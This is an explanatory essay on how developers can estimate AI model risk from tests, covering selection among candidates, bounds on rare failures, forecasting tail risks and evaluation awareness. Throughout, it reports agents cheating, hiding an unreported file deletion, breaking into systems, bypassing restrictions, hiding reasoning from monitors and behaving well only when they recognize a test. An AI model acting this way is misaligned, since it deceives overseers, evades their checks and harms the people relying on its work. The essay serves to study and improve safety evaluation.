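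### How much candidates differ

Models can differ widely on tests of cheating. The AI security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

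Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026) reports how often 20 models cheated across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. At the high end, Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A buyer choosing at random could therefore end up with a model that cheats almost 80 times as often on this test as the best one.

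These are test results, but the formula uses the spread of behavior in deployment. Suppose the 20 models' cheating rates in real use had a standard deviation of only two percentage points, and the test predicted them with r = 0.3. Choosing the top scorer would lower the expected rate by about 1.1 points. That reduction could be well worth having, but it is far smaller than the 62-point gap on the test.

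Small differences near the top of the ranking are weak grounds for choosing a model. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored 4.1%, and Faisal reports an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. A buyer who used these scores to choose between Opus 5.5 and a model at 3% or 6% would be relying largely on chance. However, the gap between Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 is far too large to be due to chance.

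The best choice also depends on which failure matters. In a prompt injection test, attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that two Gemini 4 models did best, with a 2.3% and a 2.5% chance of succumbing at least once in 15 different attacks. Yet the Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, much more often than the best performers. A buyer worried about hostile websites and one worried about faked results could reasonably choose different vendors.

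A ranking on easy tasks may not hold on hard ones. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multistep tasks with opportunities to cheat, such as skipping a verification step. Some models had exploit rates near zero on the standard tasks but higher rates on harder versions. When several candidates score near zero, the developer should make the test harder before choosing among them.

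The setup around a model can matter as much as the model. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports that simple changes to the test environment that made cheating harder cut exploit rates by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 88%, without reducing task success. A developer with one model can therefore still test several candidates by varying the safeguards.

### What employers learned about these estimates

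According to Cabrera and Raju, the formula was impractical for more than 25 years because employers had trouble putting a money value on the spread of performance. In 1979, Schmidt, Hunter and colleagues proposed asking supervisors how much money average work was worth, along with work at the 15th and 85th percentiles. On a bell curve, each of those percentiles is about one standard deviation from the average.

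Supervisors often gave very different answers. A common shortcut sets the standard deviation at 40% of salary. Cabrera and Raju found that supervisors' estimates are usually much higher than that, but in a study by Johnston they were lower. Johnston's data also didn't support the assumption that performance follows a bell curve. A developer who asks colleagues what a well-behaved model is worth should expect similar disagreement, and should check whether its choice of model changes across the range of answers.

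Small exaggerations in each part of the formula can multiply into a large one. In the National Academies' *Evaluation of Economic Claims*, a committee examined an estimate that better use of one ability test by the US Employment Service could be worth about $80 billion to employers. The estimate assumed r = 0.5, a standard deviation of 40% of wages and a service that placed only the top tenth of applicants. The committee thought 0.2, 20% and the top sixth were more realistic, which reduced the gain from 35% of wages to 5.6%. After other corrections, it put the total at $1.5 billion to $10 billion, and it advised against publishing dollar estimates because they seemed more precise than they were.

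The committee also pointed out that when one employer hires the best workers, its rivals have to hire from those who are left. The formula therefore can't show how much the whole economy would gain from testing. This objection is much weaker for AI models, because a developer can run many copies of the same model. Every buyer can choose the best-behaved model at once, as long as there is enough computing power to run it.

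More recently, psychologists have argued over the validity figures. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, concluded that hiring tests remain useful but have considerably lower validity than people had thought. They argued that earlier researchers had corrected too much for range restriction. Many studies test existing employees, whose scores may vary nearly as much as applicants' scores, leaving little to correct. Under the revised figures, structured interviews may predict job performance better than tests of cognitive ability, the long-standing favorite, according to SIOP's *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance*.

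Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, challenged the advice not to correct studies of existing employees. Some critics also objected that the revision ignored differences in job complexity. The dispute is partly about missing data, since few studies record how much applicants' scores varied before hiring.

AI developers could make the same mistake. Suppose a developer finds a correlation of 0.2 among the models it released. If scores among released models varied 60% as much as among all candidates, the corrected correlation is 0.32. If they varied 90% as much, it is 0.22. A developer who assumed 60% when the truth was 90% would overstate the gain from choosing by nearly half. Developers should keep the scores of every candidate they test, including the rejected ones, so that they don't have to guess this percentage.

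### Why the winner's score is too good

The top-scoring candidate is usually not as good as its score. The top scorer among five candidates scores, on average, 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, but if the test correlates with conduct at r = 0.3, its expected conduct is 0.35 standard deviations above the mean. For ten candidates, the figures are 1.54 and 0.46. This gap grows as the developer tries more candidates, because a larger pool gives more chances for a lucky score.

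Running the test again removes only part of the exaggeration. If the test has a reliability of 0.8, the model that scored best of five would average about 0.93 standard deviations above the mean on a second run with fresh questions. The second run corrects for luck in the first, but not for the difference between what the test measures and how the model behaves in use. To predict that behavior, the developer has to multiply the original standardized score by r.

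Adding candidates can make the choice worse if some of them can trick the test. Suppose one candidate in 100 has learned to score three standard deviations above average, although its conduct is only average, and r is still 0.3 for the others. With five candidates, the chance of including at least one that tricks the test is 5%, so the expected gain barely changes. With 100 candidates, the chance is 63%, and a candidate that tricks the test usually wins. The expected gain peaks at about 0.47 standard deviations with around 25 candidates and falls to 0.35 with 100, which is no better than choosing from five candidates when none can trick the test.

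### Training against the test

Training models to do well on a test can raise their scores without changing their conduct. If every candidate's score rises by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, so the test is as useful as before for choosing among them. But reaching a fixed passing score no longer shows that a model is safe enough, because candidates that would have failed can now pass without being any safer.

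In practice, training raises some candidates' scores more than others'. If this doubles the variance of the scores, and the added variance is unrelated to conduct, the correlation between scores and conduct falls from 0.3 to 0.21. The expected gain in conduct from choosing the highest scorer of five candidates then falls from 0.35 to 0.25 standard deviations.

Training could also make a model behave worse while its scores improve. Faisal reports research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training later became more seriously misaligned. A developer that rewards good test scores without checking how the model got them could be selecting for such models.

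Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they stay out of training data. This prevents models from memorizing answers, but it doesn't stop developers from choosing whichever version scores best. The company offers developers private comparisons of checkpoints and safeguard settings (*The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*). If a developer picked its release using a test much like the public one, selection would inflate its public score, as it does any winner's. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter hopes that developers will compete on the tracker's results, which would give them more reason to choose releases this way.

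A developer can divide its scenarios into two sets and use one to choose a model and the other to estimate how good that model is. The second set should contain different kinds of situations from the first, not just reworded versions of the same ones. Whenever the developer rejects a model based on the second set and tries again, that set also becomes part of the selection, so it will eventually need replacing.

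### When the best candidate is still too risky

Cabrera and Raju note that hiring the best applicant won't help an employer much if every applicant scores poorly. The same is true of choosing among models. The formula gives the gain over a random choice from the pool, which can be large even when every model in the pool is above the risk threshold.

With the bell-curve assumptions of the running example, choosing the top scorer changes the risk of serious failure like this:

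| Base rate | One candidate | Best of 5 | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 2.5% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 5% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 10% | 4.7% | 3.6% |
| 15% | 15% | 7.8% | 6.1% |

At the central base rate of 5%, choosing the best-scoring of five candidates cuts the risk by more than half, whereas passing the test when it is set to flag a tenth of models lowers the risk only to 4.2%. The reduction from choosing is large for such a weak test, but a developer with a 1% risk threshold should still release none of the five. The developer would need nearly 30 candidates to bring the chosen model's risk below 1%, and would then be relying heavily on the assumption that none of them can trick the test.

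Choosing among several candidates can sometimes make a release acceptable. With a 10% risk threshold and a base rate of 15%, the developer should hold a lone candidate even if it passes, but could release the best-scoring of five, which has a risk of 7.8%. This works only if the candidates' risks are largely independent. For five checkpoints that share 90% of the variance in conduct, choosing the best-scoring one lowers the risk only from 5% to 3.9%. If the test tracks everyday misconduct but not break-ins, the risk stays at 5% however many candidates the developer tries.

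The developer also can't use the same score both to choose a model and to show that it meets the threshold. If the test flags a tenth of models, the best-scoring of five independent candidates will pass unless all five are flagged, a 1 in 100,000 chance. Because a pass is almost certain, the developer learns almost nothing more about the risk from it. To judge the chosen model against the threshold, the developer needs evidence that wasn't used in the selection.

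## Bounding rare and catastrophic failures

A developer could look for that separate evidence by running the chosen model through 1,000 new scenarios. If the model had no serious failures, the result would rule out frequent failures, but the true failure rate could still be high enough to produce thousands of break-ins over a million uses.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose every run has the same chance p of a serious failure and the runs are independent. The chance of n clean runs is then (1 − p)^n. To find an upper bound on p, look for the rate at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

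(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after 1,000 runs without a failure is 3/1,000, or 0.3% per run. This means that if the true rate were above 0.3%, 1,000 runs without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.3%.

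The rule requires independent runs. If the 1,000 runs are ten repeats of each of 100 scenarios, and the model does the same thing in every repeat, the developer has only 100 independent trials and the bound is 3%.

The runs must also represent real use, including its settings. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) sampled a model's replies to one fixed prompt. They found no harmful replies at one randomness setting and four at a higher one, so testing only at the lower setting would have missed the harmful replies.

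### From a rate per task to a total over use

The risk threshold in the running example applies to a year of use, so the developer has to convert the rate per task into a total. If a model does N tasks, each with an independent chance p of serious failure, then:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−Np)

If the model did a million tasks in its first year and failed at the upper bound of 0.3% per task, it would have about 3,000 serious failures. The 1,000 clean runs therefore can't rule out that the model is very dangerous.

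The clean record also barely changes the developer's estimate of the risk. Suppose 5% of models would fail seriously, at a rate of three break-ins per million tasks, and the rest never would. A dangerous model has a 99.7% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a break-in. The likelihood ratio of a clean record is therefore 0.997, which lowers the estimated probability that the model is dangerous from 5% to 4.99%. Halving that estimate would take about 240,000 clean runs.

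### Why testing alone falls short

Engineers met this problem decades ago in aircraft software, where regulators wanted less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), the calculation starts from an observer with no prior belief about the failure rate. After a clean period of length t₀, this observer's probability of no failure in a further period t is:

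t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is only an even chance of another 1,000 without one. To have the same confidence in the next billion hours, an observer would need to have already seen a billion hours without a failure.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to test whether a system has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, waiting for a single failure would take about 1.1 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

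The table applies both approaches to a model that will do a million tasks:

| Clean test runs | 95% upper bound on the chance of a failure | Chance of a failure with no prior belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 99.9% |
| 1 million | 95% | 50% |
| 10 million | 26% | 9% |
| 100 million | 3% | 1% |
| 300 million | 1% | 0.3% |

A developer with a 10% threshold would need about 28 million clean runs to meet it using the 95% bound, or 9 million using the last column. With a 1% threshold, the developer would need about 300 million and 99 million, respectively.

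AI models are easier to test than aircraft because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. Butler and Finelli accepted that testing could work for a system that receives few inputs in use but can process each one quickly in a test. If the system in their example received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the test would take 16 days. But they warned that slower systems usually need more time per input, as AI agents do. Running 28 million short conversations at $1 each would cost $28 million, and running the same number of long agent tasks at $100 each would cost $2.8 billion.

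Other doubts also matter more when tests are easy to run in large numbers. Looking back after 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that faster computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible, so confidence was now limited by how far the simulation and the method of judging its results could be trusted. For example, if a tenth of the models that would fail in real use could never fail in the developer's simulated network, even unlimited clean runs would lower the risk that a model would fail in real use from 5% to only about 0.5%. Littlewood and Strigini added that they had never proposed a fixed limit on what testing can establish, since it depends on the system and the evidence available.

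### Adding a prior belief conservatively

A developer can't show that a failure rate is very low with a feasible amount of testing alone, and must start with some reason to believe it is low. Bayes' rule can combine that belief with the test record, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate. Few people have beliefs that detailed, and when the record contains no failures, the result depends heavily on the probabilities they make up to fill the gaps.

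Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by requiring only a partial prior belief, such as 90% confidence that the rate is below some figure. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains that the method updates every full prior distribution consistent with that belief on the evidence, then reports the worst result.

The simplest partial belief is a probability that the system has no dangerous fault at all. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, use this to explain how aircraft software can be certified. If p₀ is the probability that the software is fault-free, and q is its failure rate if it isn't, then:

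chance of surviving N uses = p₀ + (1 − p₀) × (1 − q)^N

The result is at least p₀, however large N is. Clean test runs make the second term more favorable, because software with a high q would probably have failed already.

Suppose a developer is 95% confident that its model would never break in, and then sees 1,000 clean runs. If we assume the worst possible value of q, the chance of a break-in on each task if the developer is wrong, the risk of at least one break-in is 1.3% over the next 1,000 tasks, 3.6% over the next 10,000 and 4.96% over the next million. The clean runs considerably reduce the risk over the next 1,000 tasks, but over a million tasks nearly all of the developer's confidence comes from its prior belief.

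The belief that a system is fault-free is hard to justify for a language model. Nazeri and colleagues point out that the probability of a harmful output is rarely exactly zero, because models choose their words partly at random. The belief better suits simpler software around the model, such as a barrier that blocks its access to outside networks. For the model itself, a more realistic claim is that the failure rate is probably very low.

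Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, calculate how many miles a self-driving car must drive without a death to support a claim of this kind. The claim is that the car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, who caused about 1.09 per 100 million miles, and the required confidence is 95%. The standard calculation, which uses no prior belief, requires 275 million miles. Assessors who start out 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers need 69 million, while those who start out only 10% confident of this need 476 million.

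The saving therefore depends on how well the 90% is justified. Clean driving also can't support a claim stronger than the prior belief, so in this example no number of miles could show that the car is more than 100 times safer than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior confidence on simple safety systems that engineers can verify separately. The worst-case prior for one measure of risk can also be too optimistic for another.

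The method also shows how much of an old record carries over to a new version. Suppose the old version of the car has driven the 69 million clean miles. If the assessors are 99% sure that the new version is no worse, the new version must drive about 19 million miles itself. If they are only 80% sure, it must drive about 170 million. That is more than the old version needed, because the old version had strong prior evidence of its own, while the new one relies on a comparison that may be wrong.

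A change of environment has a similar effect. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a vehicle completes 200 clean scenarios in a new setting. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raises the conservative confidence only from 84% to about 90%, and adding more would help little. An AI developer should likewise expect evidence from chat use to add limited confidence when customers start using a chat model as an agent.

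### Sampling risky situations on purpose

Instead of waiting for a rare situation to come up, a developer can test it deliberately and then correct for how rare it is. This is importance sampling. In its simplest form, the developer divides real use into kinds of situation:

overall failure rate = sum of (share of use × failure rate) over all kinds

Suppose one task in 10,000 is an impossible hacking task like those that preceded the break-in at Hugging Face. The developer runs 1,000 such tasks and sees five break-ins, a rate of 0.5%. These tasks therefore contribute 0.5% × 1/10,000, or one break-in per two million tasks of all kinds. At that rate, the chance of at least one break-in in a million tasks is 39%. Finding five break-ins by ordinary sampling would have taken about 10 million runs.

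This method works only if the developer knows where the failures occur. If break-ins also happen during ordinary tasks, the 1,000 hacking runs don't measure that risk, and the developer must bound it separately. The developer must also know how common the risky situations are. If they make up one task in 1,000 rather than one in 10,000, the risk per task is ten times as high.

A developer can also change the model instead of the situations. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes altering a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that produces harmful replies more often. The method samples replies from this version and weights each by how probable it would be from the original. This needs fewer samples, but it relies on the unsafe version failing in the same ways as the original. If the original has a rare kind of failure that the unsafe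 version almost never shows, the estimate will usually be too low.

Nazeri and colleagues object that such estimates come without guarantees. Their own method searches the tree of possible replies to a prompt, looking first where harmful ones are most likely, and adds up the probabilities of those it finds. This total is a lower bound on the true probability of a harmful reply, since the search may have missed some. It can show that a model is too dangerous to release, but not that it is safe, and each bound applies to only one prompt.

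### Extrapolating from the most failure-prone prompts

A prompt that produced a safe reply once might produce a harmful one on the thousandth try. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study mostly by Anthropic researchers, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each prompt's probability of producing the harmful behavior. They then look at how the highest probabilities grow as the number of prompts increases, and extend the trend to the number expected in deployment. This method provides information even when the tests contain no failures.

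In an invented example, the worst prompt in 100 has a one-in-10⁶ chance of producing a harmful reply, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10⁴ chance. The exponent falls from 6 to 4, a drop of a third. Under the method's assumption, it falls by another third with every further tenfold increase in prompts. The worst prompt in 10,000 would then have an exponent of 2.67, or a chance of about 1 in 460, and the worst in a million would have a chance of about 1 in 15. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest-scoring prompts.

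They tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the probability of a harmful response to the worst of 90,000 prompts, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all settings for this test, 72% of the forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

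This accuracy is impressive for events the evaluation never contained, but the misses could be large. The average error across settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of those forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by an average factor of at least about 3,000.

Jones and colleagues also forecast misaligned actions, such as seeking power or copying the model's own weights elsewhere, by giving the model multiple-choice questions under varied standing instructions. When the probability of the misaligned answer stayed at or below 0.5 throughout the evaluation, their forecast of its highest probability was off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method. They acknowledge that multiple-choice answers may not reflect how a model acts in open-ended situations. They also assumed that evaluation and deployment prompts came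 from the same source, and never tested a deployment more than 1,000 times the size of the evaluation.

Forecasts were less accurate in a later test on real users' prompts. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) took prompts marked as toxic from the public WildChat conversations and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models they tested. It was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low in one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error.

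Extrapolating from an evaluation to rare failures works only if the trend is straight and the evaluation includes the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model comply with a harmful request, an evaluation of a million prompts will probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about 100. If the model's behavior on common prompts has little to do with its behavior on these rare ones, no formula can predict the rare failures from an evaluation that lacks them. Jones and colleagues generated the prompts for each substance from a single set of instructions, so their prompts may have included fewer unexpected ones than real users would send.

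Even a large evaluation set provides little data for extrapolating to rare failures. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) notes that only a small number of the most extreme observations are relevant to extrapolation. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) recommends checks set in advance, including whether the curve fits and whether the answer changes when the analyst moves the cutoff for what counts as extreme.

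Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. They caution that a model might learn to evade the score, for example by leaking a secret later in its reply, in a part the score doesn't cover.

### Arguing that the model lacks the ability

If a model can't break into a computer even when it tries, its inclination to do so hardly matters. A developer can therefore run an ordinary capability test instead of searching for a rare event. The developer can instruct the model to attack realistic targets, give it good tools, and count its successes. If 300 such attempts all fail, the rule of three puts the success rate below 1% per attempt, with about 95% confidence.

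That bound still isn't enough for a model that makes many attempts, because a 1% success rate over 1,000 attempts a year would produce about ten break-ins. The argument is strongest when the model is far from succeeding, not just unlucky on a few hundred tries.

The argument assumes that the test brought out the model's full ability, which is false if the model recognized the test and held back. It also assumes that nobody will later give the model what it lacked during the test, such as better tools, more time or additional training. The argument no longer works for break-ins by the most capable models, because OpenAI's agents have already carried one out. It may still work for weaker models, or for harms that require skills current models lack.

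### Why correlation is a poor guide to rare failures

A validity coefficient mostly reflects common behavior, but most of the expected loss may come from a rare event. Suppose a model commits ordinary misconduct in 20,000 of a million tasks, at an average cost of $10 each, or $200,000 in total. It also has a 5% chance of a break-in that would cost $100 million, which is an expected loss of $5 million. The break-in accounts for 96% of the total expected loss, but it would add only one incident to the 20,000.

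If the developer measures conduct by counting incidents, the correlation will be almost the same whether or not the test can predict break-ins. A test could have r = 0.9 with ordinary misconduct and still do nothing to reduce 96% of the expected loss. OpenAI's simulated deployments achieved their high correlation on behaviors that appear within 100,000 replies, so that correlation is little evidence about a failure that occurs once in ten million.

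Even when a test tracks serious failures, at a given r it catches a smaller share of them as they become rarer. Suppose scores and conduct follow bell curves with r = 0.3, and the developer flags as many models as would fail. The test catches about 21% of the failing models if one in ten would fail, about 6% if one in 100 would, and only about 1.5% if one in 1,000 would. In the last case, the test still catches 15 times as many failing models as random flagging would, but it misses more than 98% of them.

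### Whether minor misconduct signals major misconduct

There is some evidence that a model that breaks small rules is more likely to break large ones, which might let developers infer rare misconduct from counts of the common kind. Before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's model had increasingly probed the systems around it during training. But this is one case, described in hindsight, and it doesn't show how often similar probing isn't followed by a break-in.

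The reply is most convincing when the minor misconduct is a necessary step toward the serious failure. To break into another organization's computers, an agent must usually get around some access restriction first. The developer can then split the rate in two:

rate of break-ins = rate of getting around restrictions × share of those cases that become break-ins

If the model never gets around a restriction in 30,000 representative runs, the rate at which it does so is below about 1 in 10,000. If the developer has also examined 3,000 cases in which earlier models got around a restriction, and none became a break-in, the share that do is below about 1 in 1,000. Together these suggest a break-in rate below about 1 in 10 million, or at most roughly a 10% chance of a break-in over a million tasks. Establishing the same limit directly would have taken about 28 million runs without a break-in.

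This greatly reduces the testing needed, but it assumes that the share of cases that become break-ins is the same from one model to the next. A more capable model might turn more of its small violations into successful attacks. Safety training could also remove common violations without affecting the dangerous ones. If it eliminated 99% of the minor cases and none of the break-ins, the test would show a hundredfold improvement while the risk of a break-in stayed the same.

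The argument is much weaker for misconduct that isn't a step toward the serious failure. An agent that exaggerates its success may be no more likely than others to attack a network. Disengagements, when a human driver takes over from a self-driving car, are a similar measure. Zhao and colleagues consider the trend in disengagements useful for planning but unsuitable as a basis for safety claims.

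A developer should raise its estimate of the risk of serious failure when a model commits minor misconduct, especially if the model was getting around a restriction. The absence of minor misconduct should lower the estimate only if the developer has evidence that the serious failure must begin with minor misconduct and that this link still holds for the new model.

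## Allowing for models that recognize the test

A clean test record is much weaker evidence if the model behaved well because it recognized the test. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, can distort a release decision more than ordinary noise does, because the models that behave well only when tested may be the ones that would fail seriously in real use.

### Why more scenarios may not help

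Running more scenarios can overcome noise, but it doesn't expose models that recognize every scenario as a test and behave well. Suppose each scenario has a 10% chance of exposing a dangerous model that behaves as it would in real use. Fifty independent scenarios would expose 99.5% of such models. If half of the dangerous models recognize every scenario and behave well, the same fifty would expose just under half of all dangerous models, and another thousand would expose hardly any more.

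Unlike noise, faking may also depend on what the result will decide. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) analyzes an employer who tests a worker of unknown type before hiring or firing. A bad worker sees which test is coming and can make an effort to imitate a good worker. The incentive to imitate depends on the stakes of the test, and the need to deter imitation limits how intensively the employer can test. The parallel with AI is loose, because deterrence requires imitation to take effort, and behaving well for the length of a test may be easy for a model.

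Repairing the models that fail a test makes a second run of the same test less useful. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models would fail seriously in deployment, and 25 of them recognize the test and pass. The developer catches the other 25 and successfully retrains them. This lowers the risk from 5% to 2.5%, but every dangerous model that remains will pass the test again.

### The floor on the likelihood ratio

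Let a be the share of failing models that always pass because they recognize the test. Let c be the share of the other failing models that the test catches, and f the false-alarm rate, as before. Then:

chance that a failing model passes = a + (1 − a) × (1 − c)

Adding items to the test can raise c toward 1, which removes the second term but leaves a untouched. An acceptable model passes with probability 1 − f, so:

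likelihood ratio of a pass ≥ a / (1 − f)

With a = 50% and f = 10%, the floor is 0.5 / 0.9, or 0.56. At a base rate of 5%, the odds of serious failure are 1 to 19, and multiplying them by 0.56 gives a risk of about 2.8%. A pass can't lower the risk any further, however many items the developer adds. For other values of a, with the same base rate and false-alarm rate, the limits are:

| Share of failing models that always pass | Lowest likelihood ratio of a pass | Lowest risk after a pass |
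|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.06 | 0.3% |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.6% |
| 25% | 0.28 | 1.4% |
| 50% | 0.56 | 2.8% |
| 75% | 0.83 | 4.2% |
| 90% | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| 100% | 1.11 | 5.5% |

A pass brings the risk down to 1% only if at most about 17% of dangerous models recognize the test and pass. If 75% do, an otherwise perfect test leaves a 4.2% risk after a pass, the same as the running example's test with r = 0.3. In the last row, a pass slightly raises the risk because the test flags some acceptable models by mistake and no dangerous ones.

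Flags lose less of their value when models recognize the test. If a share *a* of failing models escapes detection this way, the likelihood ratio of a flag falls by that share. A test that catches 5% of failing models and flags one acceptable model in 200 has a ratio of 10. If *a* is 50%, the ratio drops to 5, but a flag still raises the risk from 5% to 21%. For the weaker test in the running example, if the developer measured its r of 0.3 on models that didn't recognize the test, and half of the new failing models do, the risk after a flag is 6.5% instead of 12%. A developer with a 10% threshold would then have no reason to act on a flag.

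The floor applies only to models that recognize every scenario. Suppose a model recognizes 95% of scenarios and misbehaves in a tenth of the rest, or 0.5% of the total. It has a 61% chance of showing no misbehavior over 100 scenarios but less than a 1% chance over 1,000. Adding scenarios therefore helps when recognition is imperfect, provided they differ enough that the model's mistakes are independent.

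### How often models recognize tests

Williams and colleagues, whose simulated deployments gave mixed results as forecasts, also measured how easily GPT-5.2 can tell tests from real use. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 read complete transcripts and classified each as real use or an evaluation. The researchers also searched for reasoning in which the model stated that it was in an alignment evaluation, and for "metagaming", or reasoning about the oversight process. The scheming tests in the table check for signs that a model is covertly pursuing its own aims, and the reward-hacking tests give it chances to cheat.

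| Source of transcripts | Classified as an evaluation | Mentions an alignment evaluation | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |

Four sets of capability tests were just as easy to spot, so the range across all the traditional evaluations was 98.9% to 100%. The detector mostly relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called solution.py. Most of its mistakes on real conversations involved users testing the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

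These figures measure what GPT-5.2 can work out when someone asks it directly and shows it the whole transcript. It mentioned an alignment evaluation in its reasoning far less often, in about a quarter of the scheming tests. The true rate of recognition during a test probably lies between the two, since a model can notice something without writing it down.

More recent models raise the possibility of a test themselves. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, though it didn't necessarily conclude that it was. A developer can't use 96% as the value of a, because it measures how often one model considered the possibility, while a is the share of failing models that pass because they considered it.

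AISI's other results give reason to doubt that written reasoning shows all of a model's reasoning. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. Earlier models could do this only with problems that would take such a student up to about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they rarely managed it over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models do this without being told to. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let people monitor AI are weakening, some faster than they expected.

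A good score is hard to interpret when a model often suspects it is being tested. For example, a new model might misbehave in 3% of scenarios, compared with 40% for its predecessor, but also voice suspicion of a test much more often.

Either better training or test recognition could explain the whole improvement. If the new model suspected a test in 90% of the scenarios and behaved perfectly in all of those, then it misbehaved in 30% of the others, which is not much better than 40%. A developer can check for this by reporting misconduct rates separately for runs in which the model voiced suspicion and runs in which it didn't. The comparison is imperfect because the scenarios that look least suspicious may also offer the least temptation to misbehave.

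### Recognizing a test and acting on it

*A Framework for Eval Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats recognizing a test and changing behavior as separate questions, because a model can recognize a test and still behave as it would in real use. A model can also mistake a test for real use and yet act differently once released. In the post's example, a model designs and builds a company's security systems in a realistic test, but the company then deploys it in a different security role. The test result is a poor guide to the model's conduct in that role, even though the model never suspected a test.

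A model's suspicion that it is being tested creates a gap between test and deployment behavior only if that suspicion is more common in tests than in real use. If a model suspected a test whenever it could do serious harm, its good behavior might carry over to deployment. That safety would be fragile, because the model could learn from experience that its work has real consequences.

To find out whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behavior, researchers have to alter that awareness. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) summarizes work by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Covert harmful behavior increased when awareness was removed and decreased when it was added, as one would expect if some models behave better because they think someone is testing them. Hobbhahn also reports awareness rising from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental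 models trained with reinforcement learning. Some models searched for files with names like "grader.py" during tests. OpenAI's alignment researchers also accept that awareness has already influenced alignment results, including those for OpenAI's own model o3.

### Models that behave worse when tested

OpenAI has since found a gap in the opposite direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, restriction or obstacle and must decide how to respond. All six models had lower success rates in the evaluations than on similar decisions in real use, and for some the difference was substantial.

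The models' beliefs about the evaluation's purpose seemed to matter more than whether they recognized that they were being evaluated. The largest gaps occurred in the models that most often misstated what the evaluation was testing. When Hsu and Arnesen then told agents only that they were being evaluated, success rates did not change significantly. Stating the correct objective and stating an incorrect one shifted success rates substantially, in opposite directions. For example, an agent that thinks it is being tested for persistence might bypass a restriction that it would respect in deployment.

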